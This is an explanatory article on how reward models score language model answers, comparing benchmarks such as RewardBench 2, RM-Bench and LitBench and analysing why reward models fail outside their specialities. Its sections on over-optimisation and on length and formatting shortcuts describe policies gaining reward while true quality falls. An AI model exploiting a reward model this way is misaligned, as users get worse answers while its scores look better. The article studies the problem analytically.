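# Why no single reward model works for every task, and what conflicting reward signals do to language model training

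## What reward models are and how preference training uses them

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt, in place of a human reader or a check that the answer is correct. Developers use reward models because training a language model on feedback takes far more judgements than people can cheaply supply. Most reward models are themselves language models, adapted to grade text instead of continuing it. The language model that learns from the grades is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

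*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) makes two common claims about reward models in its abstract, and both deserve a test. The first is that reward models specialise, so training a policy on one fixed reward model across many tasks is often a poor choice. The second is that training on several at once can produce conflicting signals, which may make the policy worse. Both claims are hedged, and they are separate, because reward models could specialise sharply while conflicts between them did little harm.

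*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests how often a model picks the better of two answers, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 90.4% in reasoning and 53.6% in everyday chat. OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size, scored 71.7% in reasoning and 89.7% in everyday chat. If both models label the same pair of answers, they may well pick different winners.

### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

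The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator (a person or another model) has marked as better. To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then has to find good values for that number. The labels contain no numbers, only winners, so something must connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

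$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, averaged over all pairs, where $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the rejected one. This loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

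The reward gap measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. If 73 annotators in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 1, whether A is slightly better in a way most people notice or much better in a way a quarter of them miss.

The formula also depends only on the difference between scores. If two answers score 4 and 3, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1 and the probability at 73%. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so the worst answer to one prompt may score 7 while the best answer to another scores −2. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual form of reinforcement learning. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that comparisons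 cannot determine the scores without some extra constraint.

So two reward models have no common zero. Their units can also differ, because the formula ties the unit to how often annotators agree, and that may vary between datasets. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, and nothing fixes the unit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had this problem with synthetic labels and had to recentre and rescale their reward models before comparing them. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of several public reward models and found distributions of different shapes, few of them centred on zero.

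Reward model scores have no fixed zero or unit, which matters when raw scores are merged, as they are in many ensembles. The lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect averaging, because the constants cancel when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The lack of a common unit does, because a model with larger score differences has more influence on the average. If one reward model puts A ahead by 1 and another puts B ahead by 5, the average favours B, possibly only because the second model's score differences are generally larger.

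### Generative and implicit reward models

A generative reward model takes a prompt, an answer and an instruction to judge, and writes an assessment, often with its reasoning before the verdict. Ordinary chat models can do this without further training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) prompted such models either to pick the best of four answers or to rate one answer alone, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. The choice matters for training because picking the best of four yields a winner but no score for each answer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a shorter variant that asks the model whether the answer is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

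An implicit reward model is a chat model that already went through preference training, with its own probabilities serving as the score. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the model as it was before preference training, the score is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

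with $\beta$ a fixed positive number. In words: how much more probable did preference training make this answer?

Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit reward models on the same data from the same six starting models. The implicit models did worse on new answers of the kind seen in training and on paraphrased or translated ones, but as well or better on maths and code, which the training data did not target. The proposed explanation is that an implicit score depends on the particular tokens in an answer, so raising it for one wording may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it. On *RM-Bench* (2024), a test built around subtle errors and distracting style, preference-trained chat models by contrast beat the scalar ones. But those models were off the shelf and trained on different data, so Razin and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence about the effect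 of model type.

The distinction matters for the two claims because all four reward models in the main experiments of Nguyen and colleagues are chat models that scored answers by $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ alone, without the reference model. Rearranging the formula above shows that this raw log-probability equals the implicit reward divided by $\beta$, plus the log-probability of the answer under the reference model. The score therefore reflects how ordinary the text is as well as preference. Length also affects it, since each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative. Some of the disagreement among these four models may therefore have little to do with what they learned about quality.

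### One round of iterative training

Nguyen and colleagues train their policy in rounds, a common arrangement. With a single reward model, one round goes like this:

1. For each prompt, sample answers from the current policy. They drew 30 per prompt.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Form preference pairs, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. Thirty answers allow 435 pairs, of which they kept 10 at random.
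4. Update the policy on those pairs, then start again with fresh answers from the updated policy.

For the update they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way round reinforcement learning. The older recipe looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. That problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solve this for $r$ and out comes the implicit reward, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put it into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, for the same reason that adding 100 to both scores changed nothing. What remains is a loss in the policy's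 own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$. $s(y)$ measures how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of answer $y$ relative to the reference. $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to that change, so a smaller $\beta$ means the policy must move further to fit a label. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket grows to 0.14 and the loss drops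 to about 0.63.

Nguyen and colleagues use the previous round's policy as the reference, which limits how far the model moves in each round but not its total drift from the starting model. The loss also depends only on the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. On reasoning tasks, they add another term that rewards giving the preferred answer a high probability.

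Rafailov and colleagues derived the update this loss produces. A pair gets more weight in the update the further the policy's current ordering is from the label, and pairs the policy already orders as labelled get little. A mistaken label that contradicts something the policy has right therefore gets more weight than a correct label confirming it. If one pair appears twice with opposite labels, the combined loss is lowest when the bracket is zero, which pulls the policy back towards the reference on that pair. In theory, directly contradictory labels waste a training example. The open part of the second claim is whether they do more harm than that in practice.

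### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. Nguyen and colleagues use this method instead of training for long documents, where training would cost too much. Only the top-ranked answer matters, so if a reward model ranks most answers sensibly but overrates one rare kind of bad answer, users will get that kind more often as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include it.

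Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and it uses the score itself. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers throughout training and raises or lowers their probabilities according to the reward minus the KL penalty. The DPO loop above uses only the order of two scores, so a gap of 0.01 yields the same label as a gap of 10. In reinforcement learning the size of the gap matters, and doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Two reward models that disagree will therefore give the DPO loop contradictory labels, while in reinforcement learning their scores are added together and the model with the wider gaps dominates the sum.

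### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training so hard on a reward model's score that true quality falls while the score rises. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality, but collecting enough human labels is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead defined true quality as the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a policy against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

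For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve $R = d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. This formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and still held when tested at n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more preference data both allowed higher gold scores.

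Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew very slowly with more data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On their theory, squaring the size of the dataset raises that gain by a factor of about 1.4. They found each peak using the gold score, which nobody has in real training, and they tested best-of-n and a reweighting of pre-sampled answers without training a policy.

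DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula Gao and colleagues gave for reinforcement learning also fits DPO.

Nguyen and colleagues list over-optimisation and poor generalisation among their reasons for not relying on one reward model, but the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues failed on the same kind of prompts they had been trained on. A policy that gets worse under a single reward model may therefore be working on tasks that the reward model judges poorly, or it may have been optimised too far on tasks that the reward model usually judges well.

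## Checking a reward model task by task

A developer has to know which tasks a reward model scores reliably before they can tell over-optimisation from a reward model that scores a task badly. An average score doesn't show this, because two reward models can both average 80% while one fails at maths and the other fails at spotting false statements.

### RewardBench 2 and its six domains

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the team checked that none overlapped with twenty popular tests of language models. Otherwise, a reward model could do well on a question just because the question was in its training data.

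| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
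| Safety | 450 | Helps or refuses as the request warrants | Written rubrics and human annotators |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several valid answers | Manual writing and checking |

In the first five domains, each prompt comes with four answers, one right and three wrong, and the reward model passes if it ranks the right one first. Random guessing passes 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two answers.

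Ties instead uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose it gives red 5, green 3 and brown 2. The order is fine, but red leads green by 2 while green leads brown by only 1. The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning, because a policy would gain more from switching its answer from green to red than from brown to green.

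A domain score also depends on where its labels came from. The factuality labels come from two language models, so a high score partly measures agreement with those models. The instruction labels come from a program and are much less doubtful.

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict performance elsewhere by having 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's average score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores in the maths domain predicted results in maths and coding especially well, which is some evidence that individual domain scores are informative. The benchmark predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning much less well.

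### What choosing by domain would add

The paper lists 21 leading reward models, and the table below shows six of them. The last row gives the highest score that any of the 21 reached in each domain.

| Reward model | Maths | Ties | Factuality | Focus | Instructions | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
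| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 72.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 54.4 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 71.6 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 97.0 | 48.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 61.9 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.2 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 37.5 | 96.9 | 75.3 |
| Best of the 21 in each domain | 89.8 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 98.4 | 66.3 | 96.9 | 88.2 |

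Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest specialist of the 21 models. It has the highest maths score and the lowest safety and focus scores, differences that its average of 79.5 does not show.

The best model overall, with an average score of 84.1, is a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on preference data that people and language models curated together. A developer who always picked the best model for each domain would average 88.2, about 4 points higher.

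Nearly all of that difference comes from maths and Ties, where the overall leader trails the best model by 12.2 and 9.4 points. It trails by only 2.6 points in factuality and 0.2 in safety, and it is the best model at instructions and focus. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro for maths, the Llama-based LMUnit model for Ties and the leader for everything else would bring the average to 87.7.

Some of the 4 points is probably luck, because the last row uses the highest of 21 scores in each domain, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. With 183 maths prompts, a model's score can easily be off by 3 points either way, so the 12-point gap is real but might be somewhat smaller on new prompts. The 0.2-point gap in safety is one prompt out of 450.

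The figure also depends on how the benchmark weights its domains. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one focus prompt. If every prompt counted equally, the leader would average 88.7, picking the best model for each domain would average 91.2, and the gain would shrink to 2.4 points. Switching models would gain 12 points for a developer who needs only maths, but almost nothing for one who needs only safety. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, told VentureBeat (*Your AI models are failing in production*) that such tests let users judge models on the "dimensions that matter most to them".

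The top of the ranking changes quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash led RewardBench 2 when the Allen Institute for AI launched it in June 2025, as The Letter Two reported in *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). In the paper's later table, the model ranks seventh, with 77.7. But it scores 85.2 in maths, 7.6 points more than the new leader, so the top model overall still isn't the best at every task. The newest general-purpose models in the table date from mid-2025, so it can't show which model leads in October 2026.

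### Averages that look comparable but are not

Researchers often report a "RewardBench 2" result after changing the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its method, which leaves only 60 instruction prompts and 83 maths prompts to test on. Leaving out Ties is enough to change the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores a point below the Llama-based LMUnit model on the full average, but slightly above it without Ties.

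*RM-OPD* (2026), which trains separate reward models for maths, code and safety, uses only the maths and safety prompts. It splits each set of four answers into three pairs and counts a prompt as correct only if the judge gets all three right. A judge that guesses at random on each pair would score 12.5%, half the usual chance level. Neither paper's averages are comparable with the 84.1 above, but this doesn't make their results wrong, since each compares models under its own rules.

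### Writing quality: WritingPreferenceBench

RewardBench 2 has no domain for literary quality. A maths result can be checked, but two competent stories may differ only in quality, so a reward model that has learned to catch errors might have no basis for choosing between them.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test this. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every creative prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The benchmark includes a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least 1. It contains 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

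Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for correctness and length, but the length matching is loose. The preferred English answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long answers account for much of that gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792. A reward model that favors longer answers could therefore get some pairs right without measuring style.

The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. AceMath-7B, which Nvidia built to judge maths solutions, scored 46.8% in English and 53.5% in Chinese. These scores are only weak evidence that it did poorly because it was working outside maths.

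The English figure may belong to another model. The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B agree to the decimal in seven of eight genres, in the average and in the standard deviation. The remaining genre differs by exactly one point. Two models from different developers, one four times the size of the other, shouldn't produce such similar scores, so a copying error is likely. Without either row, the scalar average would be 54.7%, so any error hardly affects the overall result.

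The general-purpose reward models did no better. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.1% in English and 52.0% in Chinese, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 51.2% in Chinese. Maths training can't be the main reason the specialist fails, because the generalists also score close to chance.

RM-Mistral-7B is the exception, scoring 62.6% in English. This is well above chance, since random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. Ying and colleagues nonetheless describe the scalar models as a group as no better than random.

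The abstract compares the scalar models' average with 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict. But 81.8% is the English score of the best generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6% across the two languages. The average for all three generative models across both languages is 64.6%, which is about 12 points above the scalar average, not the 29 points the abstract implies.

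The paper also reports large swings between genres, with single models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly every model's score is a multiple of one eleventh. The genre therefore seems to contain only 11 pairs, and the two scores correspond to 2 and 9 correct answers. English scriptwriting, which also produced very low scores, seems to have 23 pairs. With so few pairs and so many models, guessing alone would produce some extreme scores, so these swings are weak evidence that reward models specialise by genre.

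Ying and colleagues also tested 14 chat models as judges, giving them instructions but no training for the task. The models averaged 53.9%. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best in English, with 68.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese. On 600 pairs, 42% is too low to be guesswork. More often than not, o3 chose the answer that the annotators had rejected. A low score can therefore mean that a judge consistently follows a different standard, which would pull a policy steadily in the wrong direction instead of just adding noise.

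### Fit to a requested style: RMGAP

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether a reward model's scores reflect the kind of answer the user wants. They started from an ordinary prompt, such as a request to define armed robbery, and had language models write four acceptable answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a new prompt that made that answer the most suitable. For example, a short formal definition went with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a chatty explanation went with one for a workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

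The same four answers appear with every prompt, and only the correct choice changes. A reward model that always scores the same answer highest is therefore right exactly one time in four. RMGAP measures how well a reward model adapts its choice to the prompt, not literary quality, since none of the four answers has to be better written than the others.

Zhou and Li evaluated 24 set-ups on 1,097 such groups of answers, in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The best set-up found the right answer among the four only 49.3% of the time. It used Qwen3-235B, a large chat model, to rank all four answers at once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model about thirty times smaller, reached 49.2%.

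On RMGAP's writing pairs, the scalar models scored higher than the generative ones, the reverse of what Ying and colleagues found on WritingPreferenceBench. The best scalar model judged 67.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.8% for the best generative model of similar size and 65.6% for Qwen3-235B. But the two benchmarks used different kinds of generative model. The RM-R1 models on WritingPreferenceBench were trained to be reward models, whereas Zhou and Li prompted chat models to judge the pairs in RMGAP.

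The choice of prompt made a large difference to accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 62.4% of writing pairs right when the probability of a "Yes" served as its score, but only 33.0% when it was asked for a whole number from 1 to 10. The second result is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many answers received equal scores, which count as errors under Zhou and Li's formula. A poor result for a generative reward model may therefore come from the way the developer extracts a score.

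Some reward models also change their rankings when a prompt is reworded. Zhou and Li checked how often a model ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%, although the two are almost equally accurate. In training, the less stable model would give the same request different labels depending on how it was worded. But stability alone isn't enough, because a model that always ranked the longest answer first would be perfectly stable and still useless here.

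A reward model can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. RM-Mistral-7B, the best scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench, scores 50% on RMGAP pairs and 25% on groups of four, the same as guessing. One of the eight scalar models kept its ranking across paraphrases in only 0.6% of cases, close to the 0.2% expected from random scores. This was most likely RM-Mistral-7B. A model that only ignored the prompt would keep the same ranking every time, so this looks more like a fault in how the model was run than a lack of ability, though the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

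A domain name doesn't always mean the same thing in different tests either. RMGAP's reasoning domain includes maths and code problems, but Zhou and Li kept only correct solutions, so the task is to find the one in the requested style. A reward model could do badly there and still be excellent at spotting a wrong proof. Language models also wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, and Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the groups by hand. It is unknown whether reward models would rank the same way on real users' requests.

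### What training on stories changes: LitBench

The scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench are three general-purpose reward models and one maths specialist. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model does better when trained on judgements of stories. The stories come from a Reddit forum where users write fiction to a shared prompt and vote on the results.

Votes are a rough measure of quality, because older posts have had more time to collect them and longer stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser, so that longer exposure couldn't explain the win. Finally, they removed pairs until winners were longer than losers about as often as they were shorter. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer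 ones for testing.

A scalar reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. A generative one that named the winner without giving an explanation did equally well. Among models used as judges without further training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73%, and Llama-3.1-8B got 58%. Training on the right kind of preferences added about 20 points for a model of that size.

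So scalar reward models can learn to judge stories, and their near-random scores on WritingPreferenceBench don't reflect an inherent limit of this type of model. LitBench also casts doubt on Ying and colleagues' explanation for their best model's success, which is that judging style takes explicit reasoning. When Fein and colleagues trained a generative reward model to write out its reasoning first, agreement fell from 78% to 72%. Explicit reasoning therefore isn't required, though better explanations might have helped, since that model learned its reasoning from explanations by GPT-4.1.

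Cleaning the data mattered more than having a lot of it. With a 1-billion-parameter model, agreement levelled off at 65% when training pairs were chosen without regard to posting time and at 70% when the length imbalance was left in, even though these training sets were many times larger than the cleaned one. The model trained on the length-imbalanced pairs usually picked the longer story.

The 78% was measured on pairs from the same forum as the training pairs. To test the scalar model on other stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and let the model choose the best and the worst. Human readers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. That is better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performed at chance, but still modest given that the two stories came from opposite ends of a ranking of 64. A reward model that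 predicts votes on one forum has learned that forum's preferences, which seem to carry over only partly to stories written by language models.

### Newer judges on long documents: LongJudgeBench

More capable models may have since closed the gap without special training. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judge configurations, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Their LongJudgeBench covers documents averaging about 9,250 tokens, and its creative-writing part is a sample of 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

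On those pairs, the judges averaged about 58%. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 63.9% with its reasoning mode on, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. Giving the judges written criteria barely changed the average. Newer or larger models in this group were not reliably better at judging stories, though stronger models are now available.

When Chen and colleagues checked whether long solutions reached the correct result, supplying the known answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Unlike a maths problem, a story has no known answer to supply.

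The judges' verdicts often depended on which answer came first. Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same position both times on 62% of the writing pairs, and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. Each such pair yields one right verdict and one wrong one, so it adds exactly half a point. On the remaining pairs, where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, DeepSeek-V4-Flash appears to have been right about 72% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 about 57%. Their overall scores are much closer, at 58.4% and 55.9%. A developer who makes preference pairs with such a judge could run both orders and discard the pairs where the verdict flips, but this would double the computation and, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, remove most of the data.

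### Leading everywhere and being good enough everywhere

"No single reward model suffices" can mean that no model is the best at everything, or that no model is good enough at everything. The first claim is weaker, and it can be tested on the other benchmarks with the calculation from RewardBench 2. The table compares the best single model with the best choice in each domain. For LongJudgeBench, it uses the judges without written criteria or known answers, and for WritingPreferenceBench, it uses the seven reward models' English scores.

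| Benchmark | Best single model | Best choice by domain | Gain | Hardest domain, and the best score in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 4.1 | Precise instructions, 66.3 |
| LongJudgeBench | 60.9 | 65.1 | 4.2 | Formatted research reports, 50.7 |
| RMGAP, one right answer in four | 49.3 | 50.9 | 1.6 | Writing, 45.2 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 | Role-play, 65.5 |

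The weak claim holds on the two broadest tests. On LongJudgeBench, hardly any judge leads in more than one of the seven columns of results, and GPT-5.2 ranks first at checking solutions but second to last at judging stories. On RMGAP, one scalar model leads in three of the four domains but not the fourth. In English writing, however, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B leads or ties in all eight genres, so switching models by genre would gain nothing. Even where the claim holds, choosing the best model for each domain adds only about 4 points. Choosing a model for each prompt could add more if models that are equally good in a domain make different mistakes.

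The last column matters more for the strong claim, because choosing among existing models cannot help where all of them are weak. The overall leader on RewardBench 2 is also the best at precise instructions, but it gets a third of those prompts wrong. A developer who needs that skill would do better with a verifier, since a program can check whether an answer avoids the letter u. For stories, LitBench suggests training a reward model on suitable preferences, which helped far more than choosing any of the models in the table.

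A reward model that scores 60% or 70% on a task may still be adequate for training. Zhou and Li did not train any policies with their reward models, so their results don't show how much accuracy training needs. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 could produce policies that were about equally good.

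## Finding out why a reward model fails outside its speciality

A developer whose reward model performs poorly in some domain can retrain it, build it on a different base model or replace it with a verifier. Which would help depends on why the model fails. Good evidence supports five causes, and several can affect the same reward model at once.

### Training pairs that teach only error detection

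A scalar reward model learns whatever separates preferred from rejected answers in its training pairs. If every rejected answer contains a mistake, the model can fit the labels by taking points off for mistakes. This rule scores two competent stories equally, because neither contains a mistake. In practice their scores still differ slightly, but the difference may not reflect quality.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured such a difference in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader on RewardBench 2. The model scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 pairs, by 37 points on average. When both answers gave sound medical advice but one was more polite, the average gap was about 1 point, and the model scored the politer answer higher in 40% of pairs. This is a failure only if the developer cares about politeness, in which case the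 model gives almost no signal for it.

Malik and colleagues show how much the choice of pairs matters. They trained reward models on two collections, the Tulu mixture (270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged) and the Skywork mixture (80,000 pairs from existing datasets). One starting model was Tulu 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The reward model trained from it scored 74.3 in factuality and 71.3 in focus with the Tulu pairs, compared with 62.9 and 93.7 with the Skywork pairs. The other four starting models of similar size also did better in factuality with the Tulu pairs and in focus with the Skywork pairs. Each figure is the best of several training runs, but the gaps ranged from 7 to 22 points and went the same way for all five models, so they are unlikely to be luck.

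How well a reward model catches errors also depends on the kind of error. Some wrong answers in the factuality domain are natural mistakes, and others come from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Reward models caught the planted errors more easily, so a test made only of planted errors would overstate how well a reward model catches natural mistakes.

To test for this cause, a developer can collect pairs of correct answers in which one is clearly better on the quality that matters, then compare the score gaps on these pairs with the gaps on pairs where one answer contains an error. Wide gaps for errors and tiny, inconsistent gaps for quality suggest that the training pairs never taught the quality. Wide gaps in favour of the worse answer suggest a different cause.

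### Length and formatting as shortcuts

If longer answers win more often in the training data, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, even if something else made those answers better. It will then score answers wrongly when the longer one isn't better.

*RM-Bench* includes an example about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation based on quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score by 0.19, so the longer false answer scored higher than the correct one.

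RM-Bench tests this with 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench takes nearly all its answers, both right and wrong, from GPT-4o. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt repeatedly until it had produced one correct and one incorrect solution, confirmed by known results or test programs. For chat, it was prompted to insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results. The main exception is the harmful safety answers, which come from an uncensored Llama model.

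Each answer then has three versions: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the wrong answer does in another three, and the styles match in the remaining three.

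| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, yet it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, with an accuracy of 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. A policy trained on such pairs would learn to prefer the more elaborate wrong solution about 70% of the time. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. These scores date from October 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models, but anyone can rerun the test.

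RM-Mistral-7B has one of the strongest style biases of the twenty leading models. It was also the best scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench, where the preferred answers tended to be longer, so a bias towards longer answers may explain part of its success there.

The answers compared in the "same style" column still differ somewhat in length in chat, where the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones. In maths and code, the lengths match to within about 3%.

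Giving length its own score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

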